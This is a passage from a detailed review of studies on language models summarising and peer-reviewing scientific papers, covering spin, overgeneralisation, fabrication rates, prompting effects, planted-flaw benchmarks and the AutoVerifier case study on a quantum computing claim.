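To detect uncritical repetition, researchers need to know what a model would have written if the authors had not overclaimed. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, came close to this by giving 22 models two versions of abstracts from 30 cancer trials. None of the trials had found a statistically significant effect on its main outcomes, but the original abstracts all overstated the treatment's benefit. The other versions came from a 2014 study of human readers, for which Boutron and colleagues had rewritten each abstract without the spin, at nearly the same length,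 and replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A".

In one pair of abstracts, the time before patients' cancer progressed did not differ significantly between two treatments (P = 0.43). The conclusion in the original abstract was that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", which was changed in the rewritten abstract to "was not more effective than comparator B".

The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. A model that relied on the trial's results would give similar scores for both versions of the abstract. On average, the models scored the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the clinicians and researchers in the 2014 study. All 22 models were more affected than the human experts.

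Many of the models could recognise spin. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained any, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet spin affected the ratings of even models that were right more than 80% of the time more than it affected the experts' ratings. This fits the explanation that models can often question a claim but don't unless the request calls for it.

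Yun and colleagues then asked the models to summarise the abstracts in language suitable for a ten-year-old. Three models rated the treatments again after reading only these summaries. Their ratings were higher for summaries of the abstracts with spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. The more favourable impression must therefore have come through the summaries.

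The size of that effect is uncertain because it depended more on which model rated the summaries than on which model wrote them, and no people rated them. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models amplified the spin or only passed it on.

This experiment comes closest to testing uncritical repetition directly because the authors' account of the trial changes while the trial stays the same. The version without spin provides an example of a more careful account, which a comparison between one summary and its source lacks.

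However, the rewritten abstracts could include results that the authors had left out. In the pair above, the rewritten version added death rates and another outcome on which the treatments did not differ significantly. Some of the change in the models' ratings may therefore be a reasonable response to extra evidence, but that doesn't explain why their ratings changed so much more than the experts' did. The models also read only abstracts, so the test does not show whether a model with the full paper would have used its tables to correct the authors.

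A second experiment used 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Spin raised the models' ratings by 1.99 points on average. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin and may have left some in, which would make the measured difference smaller. No human experts rated these abstracts.

### Models and human writers

Peters and Chin-Yee used summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for clinicians, as a human baseline for the 100 full articles. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones.

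The paper's abstract describes this odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries contained generalised conclusions, odds 4.85 times as high would put the models' share at 68%, a little over twice as high.

The ratio varied widely between models, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee did not include any Claude models in this comparison, although those had done best on abstracts. *Journal Watch* is also a high standard for comparison. University press officers would probably have done worse, given how often Sumner and colleagues found exaggeration in their releases.

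*Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* compares the model's summaries of 204 papers with the original lay summaries, which were written by people. Two raters scored factual accuracy from 1 to 5. One gave the top mark to 82% of the model's summaries and 71% of the originals, and the other gave it to 79% and 62%. This result does not contradict Peters and Chin-Yee, because a rater looking for factual errors may accept a present-tense claim that their coders would count as a generalisation.

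Professional science writers were harder to satisfy. SciPak, the press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, writes short summaries of new papers for reporters. From the end of 2023, the team spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could do the same. In a September 2025 report quoted in CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, the team concluded that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

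In *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, Abigail Eisenstadt described to Fogarty a trial she led, in which ChatGPT Plus summarised about 64 papers that her team's writers had already covered. It summarised each paper in response to three prompts: a general request for a lay summary, a request for a precise summary that a high school student could follow, and one based on the team's own template. The writers then scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for how compelling they were and how well they would fit among the team's own. The average scores were between 2 and 3.

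Eisenstadt mainly distinguished between transcribing a study and translating it. ChatGPT Plus could restate what a paper said, but it rarely explained what the results meant or how they fitted into the field. Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* adds that ChatGPT was weak on methods and limitations, especially when a paper had several differing results. It did much better with review articles. According to Eisenstadt, this was because review authors have already interpreted the research, so a model only has to transcribe their interpretation.

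The writers also saw ChatGPT Plus make claims stronger. One paper reported a correlation between higher childhood body mass index and schizophrenia that disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT Plus suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt said in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (The Last Word on Nothing, 2025) that an editor would have to read the study and its methods to catch such an error, which would cancel out the time saved.

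The trial is weak evidence of how models compare with people, because the writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT Plus and were comparing them with their own work. Eisenstadt defended using the writers as judges partly because someone who had covered a study would notice if a summary left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. A judge who had not read the paper could miss both.

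Such omissions are also a problem for ordinary readers. Spitale and Germani (2026) propose in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for reading the literature should report how much information they removed and how easily a reader could recover it.

The AAAS team did not count how often ChatGPT Plus repeated authors' overclaims, so its trial supports only the narrower finding that an early version of ChatGPT Plus restated papers better than it examined them.

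### Fabrication

*Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few recent studies to measure how often summaries of papers contain errors. Two people and three versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4 and 5) each wrote short summaries of the same 15 highly cited articles. Two assessors then checked whether each claim in a summary appeared in the article.

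| Assessor and writer | No errors | One minor error | One major error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1, ChatGPT | 64% | 16% | 2% | 18% |
| Assessor 1, people | 83% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Assessor 2, ChatGPT | 36% | 9% | 11% | 44% |
| Assessor 2, people | 73% | 17% | 3% | 7% |

Both assessors found more errors in ChatGPT's summaries than in those written by people, but they disagreed about how many. The difference between the two groups of summaries was statistically significant only for the second assessor. The summaries carried no names, but the second assessor correctly guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written them more than 90% of the time. The first assessor had produced ChatGPT-5's summaries for the study. Knowing the source could have influenced either assessor's judgements.

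The percentages include misread details as well as fabrications. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 gave the wrong name for a brain region. Some of the content was plainly invented. ChatGPT-4 described a review article as research that used several experimental methods, and ChatGPT-5 once summarised a paper about human papillomavirus when the assigned article was about disorders of the jaw joint.

The table reports one set of percentages for all three versions, so it does not give an error rate for ChatGPT-5 alone. The two older versions were also at a disadvantage because they received the article's text without its figures. An error rate of 36 to 64% is therefore a poor estimate for current models.

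ChatGPT commented on both the quality of a study and its place in the literature in 73 to 80% of summaries, compared with 10 to 27% for people. So models sometimes do more than repeat a paper, but their comments were not always right. In six of its 15 summaries, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" because a review had not searched the literature systematically. Colder Carras and colleagues agreed that this was a weakness but considered "publication bias" the correct term.

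### What a better prompt achieves

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether asking a model to be accurate helps by adding an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. A third prompt told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, because an earlier study had found that this wording improved answers to other tasks. The table shows the net increase in generalised conclusions for 100 medical abstracts.

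| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all the abstract summaries. It made the problem worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, though DeepSeek did much worse with it and LLaMA 3.3 did better.

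Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The instruction may instead have been too vague. A sentence in the present tense isn't usually considered inaccurate, so a model could follow the instruction and still broaden the claim. Vagueness would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

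More specific instructions have worked better. The AAAS writers were tired of the word "groundbreaking" and told ChatGPT Plus to stop using it. According to Briefly, the hype words went away when the prompts addressed them. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend telling models to report results in the past tense, but did not test that prompt.

Yun and colleagues tried several methods to make models less susceptible to spin. They evaluated each method by how much higher a model rated a treatment when the abstract contained spin.

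| Prompt | Average effect of spin on the rating |
|---|---|
| Rate the treatment | 3.38 points |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier judgement about spin | 2.59 points |
| Rate it, given the correct answer about spin | 1.94 points |
| Look for spin first, then rate it in the same response | 1.14 points |
| Human experts, no special instructions | 0.71 points |

Prompting the model to look for spin first removed about two thirds of spin's effect on its ratings. In one example, GPT-4o Mini gave a treatment 7 points when the abstract contained spin and 3 when it didn't. After looking for spin, it gave 4 and 2. This prompt worked better than telling the model the correct answer, perhaps because the model had to examine the abstract itself before rating the treatment.

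The benefit was less consistent on the 150 abstracts from other fields. Giving models their own earlier judgements made no difference (2.00 points versus 1.99), and having them look for spin first helped less than it had with the cancer trials. Giving them the correct answer reduced the effect to 1.05 points, but in practice someone would have to identify the spin beforehand. Yun and colleagues tested these prompts only on ratings, so it is unknown whether the prompts would also keep spin out of a plain-language summary.

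Evidence on whether prompting reduces other kinds of error is limited. In the prostate cancer study, a longer prompt did not significantly improve factual accuracy, but about four in five summaries from the plain prompt had already received top marks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) reports a pilot study of prompts meant to reduce hallucination, but measures success by how closely a summary matches a reference text in words and meaning. As with ROUGE, a repeated overclaim can therefore raise the score.

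Besides the prompt, a model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, can also matter. In Peters and Chin-Yee's analysis, setting it to 0 instead of 0.7 lowered the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Programmers can change this setting, but most people who use a chat assistant through its website can't.

### Results for newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, but their results for abstracts are more mixed. With the plain request, only ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 had larger increases than all four older models. The other four newer models had smaller increases than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

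Comparing models from the same company further supports the conclusion. The net increase rose from 31 with LLaMA 2 to 69 with LLaMA 3.3, and from −1 to 11 to 20 across the three Claude models. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 14 to 30 to 45, then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5. On full articles, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo. But the study tested no models from after March 2025, so the trend is weak evidence about later ones.

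Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on 2026 models. Grawitch informally tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. One article and two models are too few to show that the problem has gone away. It might persist, since Peters and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 rated generics as even more widely applicable and credible than laypeople did. However, they asked it to rate sentences, not to write summaries.

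The other experiments are no more current. Yun and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, and the AAAS trial ended at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. Eisenstadt said in late 2025 that the team had no plans to repeat the trial, and that a future test should take about a month rather than a year because the models change so quickly.

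## Tests on papers with planted or known flaws

Yun and colleagues changed how an abstract described a trial without changing the trial itself. Other researchers have applied a similar idea to whole papers. They take a sound paper, alter it so that the evidence no longer supports one of its claims, and check whether a model's assessment changes. If the model rates both versions equally well, its assessment doesn't depend on whether the evidence supports the claim.

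Most of these tests ask the model for a peer review rather than a summary. Reviewers are expected to criticise, so a model that misses a flaw in a review would probably also miss it in a plain summary.

### Damaging a sound paper

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, divide a paper's reasoning into four levels. The method describes the experiments, and the results are what they produced. The conclusions interpret the results, and the finding presents the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. A result is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly have produced it. A conclusion is sound if the results it interprets are sound and together support it, and a finding is sound if its conclusions are sound and together support it.

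In the invented paper on image classifiers, the method is to time both ways of training on ten datasets, and the results are the 20 training times. The conclusion is that the new method has a lower average training time, and the finding is that it is faster. The conclusion follows from the results, but it isn't enough to support the finding, which sounds as if it applies to every dataset.

Dycke and Gurevych tested the links between results, conclusions and finding because a reader can mostly check them from the paper alone, while judging a method takes knowledge of the field, such as which baselines are strong. They had GPT-4o-mini extract the four levels from each paper and then write up to three damaged versions, each with a different kind of edit.

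| Level | Edit | Original | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Goes further than the conclusions | A speech model beats text-only baselines and earlier speech methods | It beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments did not produce | A training method raises accuracy on a maths test by 5% | It also achieves a gain of 7% |
| Result | Weakens or reverses a result that a conclusion depends on | ChatGPT's consistency score is 0.907 | The score is 0.807 |

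A model's review can change when anything in the paper changes, even the spelling. As a control, Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits, in which they switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language errors, or altered the layout. A reviewer that follows the reasoning should react more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones.

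The final collection has 931 altered versions of 133 papers from six AI conferences, 391 with damaging edits and 540 with harmless ones. Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each altered version with the review of the original on three measures:

- the number of soundness-related topics in the review, which should rise when the reasoning is damaged
- the share of positive statements, which should fall
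- the overall score, which should also fall.

### No measurable reaction

None of the 12 automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to damaging edits than to harmless ones on any measure. The reviewers included general models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, a system in which several models discuss the paper, and two models trained on peer reviews.

To check that the measures could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer. For every altered version of a paper, they reworded GPT-4o-mini's review of the original. If the version was damaged, they also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. These reviews differed significantly on all three measures.

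They ranked the reviewers by

z = |D − H| / s,

where D is the average change in the reviews after damaging edits, H is the average change after harmless edits, and s is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. If harmless edits leave the average score unchanged with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and damaging edits lower it by 0.1 points, then z is 0.2. Averaged over the three measures, z was 1.70 for the simulated reviewer, 0.13 for the best real one and 0.02 for the worst.

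The simulated reviewer had an advantage, because its reviews of a paper were all rewordings of the same text. The real reviewers wrote a new review each time, and even harmless edits to the paper changed much of what they wrote. Dycke and Gurevych measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of statements they shared by the total number of distinct statements in the two. Between reviews of an original paper and a harmless variant, the overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57 across reviewers. With this much variation, a reviewer could mention some of the planted flaws without a clear change in its averages.

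In a later study, *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) took 115 papers from the same collection, each with one damaging edit, and counted how often a review listed the flaw among the paper's weaknesses. Three review systems built on a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, listed it in 15 to 21% of cases. The ProReviewer system, which keeps a log of claims and updates their status as it reads, listed it in 27%. In some of the failures, ProReviewer had recorded the flaw in its log but left it out of the review.

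### How far to trust the test

Three researchers in language processing checked samples of the material for Dycke and Gurevych and judged 77% of the extracted results, conclusions and other parts factually accurate. They also examined 92 damaged versions and judged that the edits made the paper less sound in 90% of cases, were plausible in 91%, and changed no more than necessary in 79%.

The 90% figure matters more, because a model can damage a paper's reasoning even if it has summarised part of that reasoning badly. But it is also the least certain, since the researchers often disagreed about whether an edit did any damage, with agreement of only 0.20, not far above chance. For example, adding the word "significant" could be a false statistical claim or just loose wording. Some overly mild edits would weaken the average reaction, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one.

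Dycke and Gurevych list other limits. They edited text, tables and captions but not figures, used only papers on AI and language processing, and assumed that accepted papers were sound. They also expect planted errors to differ from those in real papers. Even so, they argue that a reviewer that fails this test will also fail on real papers. That is plausible for overclaims like those they planted, but real papers contain many other kinds of error.

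The test also can't show whether a model missed the relevant passage or failed to recognise the problem in it. Benchmarks that give a model both a claim and the evidence for it test only whether it can recognise the problem. The reviewer models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Asking for errors directly

Models do better in studies that ask them to look for errors. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 list the main claims of papers accepted at a machine learning conference, then rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. To remove easy cases, the researchers discarded errors that a model could find in the paper it had altered. Filtering removed 61% of Gemini's errors and 93% of GPT 5's, leaving 713 altered papers with one error each.

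Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten passages that might contain errors for each paper, with the most serious first. GPT 5 did best, listing the passage with the planted error for 39% of papers. The other models ranged from 20 to 35%. When only the first passage counted, no model got above 9%. Models got credit for listing the right passage even if they didn't explain what was wrong, so the task was easier than writing a correct criticism. But the filters had made the errors unusually hard to find, so the 39% figure doesn't show how many ordinary errors GPT 5 would find.

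*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used real errors instead. The researchers collected papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment that identified the mistake. The test set had 245 papers, about half in mathematics and most of the rest in physics. Each model could report up to five critical problems. Two of the tested models also judged whether any reported problem matched the author's comment.

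OpenAI's o3 identified the stated error in 48% of papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified it in only 11% of the PDFs, largely because it reported no problems in 65% of them.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. For o3's reports on the PDFs, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a match in 80% of papers, while o3, judging its own reports, counted one in 50%. Gemini sometimes guessed. For example, when a report criticised an unnumbered equation and the author's comment mentioned equation 13, Gemini said it was "extremely likely" that the two equations were the same. Zhang and Abernethy counted only matches that both judges accepted.

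Most of the other problems o3 reported may have been false alarms. On average, both judges accepted about 30% of its reported problems as real. No expert checked the problems, so this is only a rough estimate.

### Why the results disagree

Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the kind of error. A model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula by remembering the correct version. But to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from a table, it has to compare two parts of a paper it has never seen. They suggest that earlier studies found high detection rates because models could catch many of the errors they tested from memory.

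What a model remembers from training does seem to help it find some errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors, including false statements about cited work, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because the models know the machine learning literature better. More of the citation errors in machine learning could also be caught with general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

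But memory can't explain everything, because the errors in FLAWS break claims specific to each new paper, and the withdrawn papers include faulty proofs of new lemmas. In their comparison, Dycke and Gurevych also mistakenly attribute a detection rate of about 40% in Zhang and Abernethy's study to GPT-4o-mini, one of the models they tested themselves. That study used o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the errors.

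The wording of the request also affects whether a model reports a flaw. Dycke and Gurevych asked for a general review, which leaves less room for a planted flaw because it also covers novelty, clarity and experiments. Xi and colleagues asked only for errors, as did Zhang and Abernethy.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, ran four systems that write general reviews on papers from Zhang and Abernethy's test set. The reviews matched the author's stated error in only 2 to 16% of cases. However, the systems used different models from those Zhang and Abernethy tested. The system with 16% ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 12% with the same judge when asked directly for errors in the PDFs. So this comparison can't separate the effect of asking for a general review, rather than for errors, from the effect of the model.

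Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested the same models on the same papers with different prompts. The papers were 55 conference submissions containing 145 errors. Some errors strengthened a claim beyond the results, for instance by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22% when the prompt also told them to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the text against the figures. This is good evidence that models overlook some errors because nobody asked them to check. But these two models still missed 78% of the errors when asked, so the lack of a request explains only some of their misses.

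### Newer models

Zubeldia and colleagues tested more recent models with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report. The other was 978 lines long and explained how to check a paper's mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. The table shows the share of all planted errors that each model found.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
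|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.5 found most of the errors even when it was reviewing freely. It found about two thirds of the errors in a category that ranges from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the rest of the paper. Those contradictions are the most relevant to uncritical repetition. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that automatic reviewers can't detect faulty reasoning. But Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about one error in nine with the same request, so users can't assume that every recent model is good enough.

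In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), GPT-5.5 again did best among the individual systems, finding 71 of 100 planted errors. All the systems together found 93, including 22 of the 29 that GPT-5.5 missed.

The detailed instructions led to more false criticisms. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the models on unaltered papers and had other models judge the criticisms. In machine learning, 12 to 23% were clearly false with the detailed prompt, compared with under 10% with the short one. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. The samples were small, and a person checked the scoring of detected errors for only one paper.

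Benchmarks such as FLAWS and SPECS rely on planted errors, which give researchers a known answer but may be easier to find than real ones. The best system that Teo and colleagues tested found more than 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims, but 16% of the real errors in the withdrawn papers, or 26% if a similar criticism counted as a match. The difference in field may explain some of this drop, because the systems were designed for machine learning and the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics.

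Newer models are also better at finding real errors. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors acknowledged. The best model in the original tests found 21% of the faulty equations and proofs in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found over 50%, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), although part of the gain came from a grader that was better at recognising different descriptions of the same error.

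*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test on mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. Even after eight runs, both checking methods had missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the corrections. Some of these may be real errors that nobody had recorded, which is also a problem with SPOT.

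### False but consistent papers

All these tests depend on the paper containing something a careful reader could find, and fabricated papers may contain much less of it. In *BadScientist* (2025), model reviewers often recommended accepting fabricated papers, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity, and attempts to detect the fabrication did little better than chance.

The edits by Dycke and Gurevych show the limits of checking a paper for consistency. They changed ChatGPT's score from 0.907 to 0.807 but left conclusions elsewhere in the paper that depended on the old number, so a reader could find the flaw by comparing the new score with those conclusions. If they had also changed every sentence that depended on the score, the paper would have been consistent despite the false score.

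The same could happen with the invented paper if its authors falsified the table so that the new method took 12 minutes on all ten datasets. The average would be 12 minutes, and "our method is faster" would agree with every row, so an intra-document check would label the claim as supported. This is false support, the labelling of a flawed or doubtful claim as supported, and it would occur even if the checker compared the claim with the table correctly.

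*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports this limit in a test on small scientific tasks. A program traced the numbers in each report back to the results file and the log. It flagged every inconsistency, but could not detect a false result that matched across the report, the results file and the log. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications, and a later check found that it had identified a real fault in 21 of them. So a model can sometimes recognise a false result that is consistent, at least when the material is short and the fault is planted. Where training times were falsified, running the authors' code and timing it would be a more dependable check.

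## A worked case: six layers applied to a quantum computing claim

When a paper is consistent but misleading, a checker needs evidence from outside it. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered pipeline that checks a paper's claims against the paper itself, then against other papers, and finally against commercial information about that paper's authors. A team at Purdue University built it for intelligence analysts who have to judge new technologies. The team had no expertise in quantum computing, and demonstrated the pipeline on one disputed paper in that field.

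### The claim

Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Quantum Advantage with Digital Quantum Optimization*, report that a quantum computer found good solutions to certain problems faster than two standard programs on ordinary computers. The researchers work for Kipu Quantum, a Berlin company, and ran their algorithm, BF-DCQO, on IBM processors with 156 qubits.

Each problem has up to 156 variables, and each variable s is either +1 or −1. The aim is to choose the values that minimise

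H = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ Kᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ,

where h, J and K are random weights on single variables, pairs and triples. Flipping one variable lowers some terms and raises others, so a program that only accepts improvements soon gets stuck.

BF-DCQO combines a quantum processor with ordinary software. It starts with simulated annealing, a standard method that flips variables one at a time and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The quantum processor then produces thousands of candidate solutions, biased towards the one from annealing. An ordinary program improves the best candidates with further flips, and the improved candidates set the biases for the next round.

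Chandarana and colleagues compared BF-DCQO with simulated annealing on its own and with CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver. On 20 problems, BF-DCQO reached solutions about 2 to 9% short of the best possible, and CPLEX took 2 to 85 times as long to match them. BF-DCQO's largest lead over simulated annealing was "more than" 3.5×.

The paper calculates the quantum processor's time from an assumed rate of 10,000 candidates per second instead of measuring it. In the case with the 85× speedup, the calculated time for 2,000 candidates was 0.2 seconds, and the ordinary processing added 0.007 seconds. CPLEX needed 17.5 seconds.

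### The six layers

AutoVerifier started from the question of whether the paper achieves "true runtime quantum advantage". The table shows each layer's purpose and output.

| Layer | Input | Output | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus construction | A question or topic | A searchable database of papers, figures and metadata | 11 sources |
| 2. Claim extraction | The database | Claims in a fixed form, with evidence levels and comparable units | 17 entities and 20 claims from the target paper |
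| 3. Intra-document verification | Claims and the paper they come from | Verdicts, overclaim warnings and a consistency score | 6 claims supported, 8 partly supported, 3 overclaims, 3 neutral |
| 4. Cross-source verification | Claims from different papers | Agreement labels and reasons for contradictions | Two outside evaluations contradict the advantage |
| 5. External signals | Companies, people and products | Funding, conflicts of interest and dependencies | The authors' company sells the algorithm |
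| 6. Hypothesis matrix | Everything above | Hypotheses with a confidence level and a label | The advantage is a "Likely Hallucination" |

The 11 sources were the target paper, four other papers led by Kipu, three rebuttals, two benchmarks and a framework for judging claims of quantum advantage.

The layers were less separate than they appear in the table. Du and colleagues built two versions of the system. One sends different layers to different models, but the published results come from the other, in which a single Claude Code agent received the question and the instructions for all six layers in one prompt. The same agent extracted each claim, judged it and wrote the final label, so a mistake in an early layer could go unnoticed in the later ones.

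### Claims as triples

The second layer rewrites each claim as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (BF-DCQO, executed-on, IBM Heron). Software can link triples that share a subject or object. AutoVerifier used such links to connect one author to Kipu, Kipu to a product called Iskay, and Iskay to the algorithm under test.

Each triple also gets one of five evidence levels:

- Level 1: experimental data
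- Level 2: simulation results
- Level 3: theoretical estimates
- Level 4: citations of other work
- Level 5: assertions by the authors without direct evidence

The central claim became the triple (BF-DCQO, outperforms, SA by more than 3.5× / CPLEX by up to 80×), at level 1. Both the triple and the level leave out something important.

A triple has no place for conditions. Chandarana and colleagues claim an advantage for "specific" problems, and they used different sets of problems for the comparisons with CPLEX and simulated annealing because problems that were hard for one were easy for the other. The triple merges the two comparisons and drops the restriction. Similarly, the triple (new method, is faster than, standard method) would omit "on one dataset of ten" from the claim in the invented paper on image classifiers.

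Level 1 fits the quality of the solutions, which came from real hardware. But the claim is about runtimes, which were calculated from a formula and an assumed rate, and that is closer to level 3.

The same layer also converts measurements to common units and checks whether they measure the same thing. AutoVerifier found that the quantum times left out transpilation, the translation of an algorithm into instructions for a particular processor, while the annealing times left out about 1.65 seconds of start-up. It concluded that the two runtimes weren't comparable.

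### What the internal checks caught

The third layer runs three checks on a paper. It looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each claim, assesses whether the methods could justify the results (including whether the baselines are fair), and searches for overclaims. Overclaims include conclusions that go beyond the data, claims that omit known limitations, and predictions that read like results.

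AutoVerifier's best finding was that the "factor of 80" is a single outlier and the median is about 5 to 7×. The target paper's appendix confirms this, with a largest lead of 84.7×, a next largest of 48.4×, and a median of 6.3×. Finding this doesn't require understanding quantum computing, but a summary based on the abstract and conclusion would miss it.

Other findings were only partly right.

| AutoVerifier's finding | What the target paper contains |
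|---|---|
| The abstract projects an advantage of "several orders of magnitude" without evidence | No supporting analysis, but the sentence includes "we expect" and "potentially" |
| The conclusion mentions industrial-scale problems, though the tests used only synthetic ones | Correct, although the wording is "could be capable" |
| The abstract and conclusion drop the hedges used in the methods | The abstract ends with an unqualified advantage, but it also limits the result to specific problems, and the conclusion adds "under specific conditions" |
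| The advantage appears only on the hardest of 250 problems | That problem was for beating both competitors at once; the comparison with CPLEX covers 20 problems |
| CPLEX ran on a single processor thread | On the hardest problem it also ran on 5, 8 and 10 threads, and took 31 to 51 seconds |

AutoVerifier rated the first two findings "severe". Chandarana and colleagues speculated beyond their data but worded both statements as speculation. An analyst who read only AutoVerifier's account would think the paper less careful than it is.

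The published results also omit stronger evidence from the same paper. An appendix table compares BF-DCQO with simulated annealing on 14 problems. On six, annealing found a better solution in a calculated 0.6 seconds than BF-DCQO did in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. With 6 seconds, annealing did better on 12. For each problem size, the chart in the main text shows only the problem on which BF-DCQO did best.

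The large leads over CPLEX have a similar weakness. Chandarana and colleagues write that simulated annealing can solve problems of this type optimally within "a few thousand sweeps", where a sweep is one pass through all the variables. At their figure of 6 microseconds per sweep, 3,000 sweeps take about 0.02 seconds, and 100 such runs would take less than 2 seconds. So for at least some of these problems, the best competitor was probably simulated annealing, which BF-DCQO itself uses as its first step, rather than CPLEX.

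One passage contradicts its own chart. It states that annealing solved fewer problems as the weights became less extreme, then concludes that more extreme weights were harder for annealing. According to the caption, the chart counts failures, not successes, so it supports the conclusion but not the first statement. A check that compares text with figures should catch this error, but AutoVerifier's published findings don't include it.

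### How low is a score of 30%?

AutoVerifier gave the target paper a consistency score of 30% because the paper's own evidence fully supported 6 of the 20 claims. The score depends heavily on how the other 14 claims are counted.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only fully supported claims count (AutoVerifier's rule) | 6/20 | 30% |
| The same, leaving out neutral claims | 6/17 | 35% |
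| Partly supported claims count half | 10/20 | 50% |
| The same, leaving out neutral claims | 10/17 | 59% |
| Partly supported claims count fully | 14/20 | 70% |
| Everything except an overclaim counts | 17/20 | 85% |

AutoVerifier's rule gives the lowest of these scores, partly because it counts neutral descriptions against the paper. Excluding those descriptions and giving half credit for partial support seems fairer, and almost doubles the score.

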